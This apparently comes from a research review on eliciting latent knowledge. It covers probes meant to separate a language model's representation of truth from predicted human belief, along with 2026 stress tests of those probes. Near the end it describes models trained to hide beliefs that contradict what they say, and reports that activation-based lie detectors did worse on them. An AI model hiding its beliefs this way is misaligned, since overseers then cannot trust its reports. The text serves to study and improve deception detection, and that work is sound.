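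*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives reasons to be cautious about this hope. As the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed, translating it into human concepts may become more complicated, while simulating a person stays equally complex, so the human simulator could eventually be the simpler reporter. A predictor trained on human behaviour also already contains a model of people, which a reporter might reuse. Predicted human belief could then be represented as simply as truth.

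Farquhar and colleagues argue that there are more than a few candidates, because representing the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs may be roughly coherent. Nobody has counted how many a model represents at once, and the number probably depends on the prompt.

Ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels could in principle single out one of 1,024 candidates, but each label has to come from a question on which the remaining candidates disagree. People cannot supply a correct label that separates truth from their own beliefs, because on any question where the two differ, they will give the wrong label.

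### Stress tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. Besides CCS and principal components, they tried several ways of prompting the model directly. They also tried *easy-to-hard* probes, which are trained on simple labelled statements comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they will work on harder questions.

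In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers made one of the solutions stand out, chosen at random:

| Added feature | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the answer | A drop of more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most damaging of the three because it is the most salient to the model. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference here, although it had helped stop a fictional expert from influencing Laurito and colleagues' probes.

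Another test used real political statements, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, as it should. But even when the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly every method agreed more with the political labels than with the correctness labels. This may be partly because a model of this size knows too little about the claims. But the argument from meaning also predicts trouble with features like political leaning, which a good paraphrase leaves unchanged.

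The one exception was an *ensemble*, which combines many probes in case at least some of them track the truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 principal components, either by voting or by giving more weight to those that did well on the easy labelled statements. These ensembles avoided following political leaning, but on comments from a news site they still tended to detect toxicity when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit.

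Training a probe on easy labelled data, such as which of two numbers is larger, helped in some cases but evidently doesn't always teach it to find truth elsewhere. In a test of detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, as they might be in practice. An easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no method that relied on the unlabelled examples exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. It also followed political leaning in the test on political statements.

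Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, so nearly all the variation in its scores should come from the maths. If it is equally confident about both, the maths accounts for 50% of the variation. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. Canavan and colleagues add on Anthropic's research blog that one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. These results are a further difficulty for Burns's 50/50 test, because the methods don't reliably give middling scores even where nobody could be sure of an answer.

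The researchers found all these failures because they had the correct labels. On questions that people can't answer, a user would see only consistent, confident answers.

### Evidence that could separate the two

If preserving meaning can't distinguish truth from human belief, the views have to differ in something that affects only one of them. In the vault, what people believe depends on the camera, while the truth depends on the diamond. Staging all four combinations would separate the two:

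| Diamond | Camera shows | "The diamond is in the vault" | Predicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Gone | Empty vault | 0 | 0 |
| Gone | Diamond | 0 | 1 |
| Present | Empty vault | 1 | 0 |

If the diamond is gone in two situations but the camera shows a different picture in each, a truth probe should give the same output for both, while a probe for what viewers believe should not. If the picture is the same in both but the diamond is gone in only one, the truth probe's output should change and the belief probe's should not. Training on these pairs should keep the probe from learning what viewers believe, as random recolouring kept colour from being learned in the toy pictures. The designer has to know what really happened to the diamond to make the pairs, so the probe may still learn what the designer believes, but it would at least no longer report what someone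 fooled by the camera believes.

Role-play gives similar evidence for language models, since a prompt can change a character's beliefs without changing the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to tell the answers apart. All eight also failed at least one of three further tests, in which the truth conflicted with the likelier answer, the character's private belief or a formatting instruction.

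A new probe passed all three tests. Its training data covered elementary facts and included answers that conflicted with the instructions, so whether an answer followed the instructions was no longer a reliable sign of its truth. This supports the idea that a probe learns to separate what its training examples separate. However, von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly and people could check, so a probe for the beliefs of a well-informed person would also have passed.

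Some claims that nearly everyone once believed were false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) contrasts claims that people of a past era believed with claims that were false by the standards of that era. This contrast can help distinguish truth from what a particular group believed, though the labels still reflect today's beliefs.

Another option is to test probes on models whose beliefs researchers have established separately. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because the selection favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning.

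The most direct evidence comes from questions that people can't answer at the time but can later settle by measurement. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected the position by one degree. Researchers could record a probe's outputs before such a measurement, then compare them with the result and with what experts had expected. Only cases where the experts were wrong would help separate truth from their beliefs. A probe that passed would still have to generalise to questions that nobody can ever settle by measurement.
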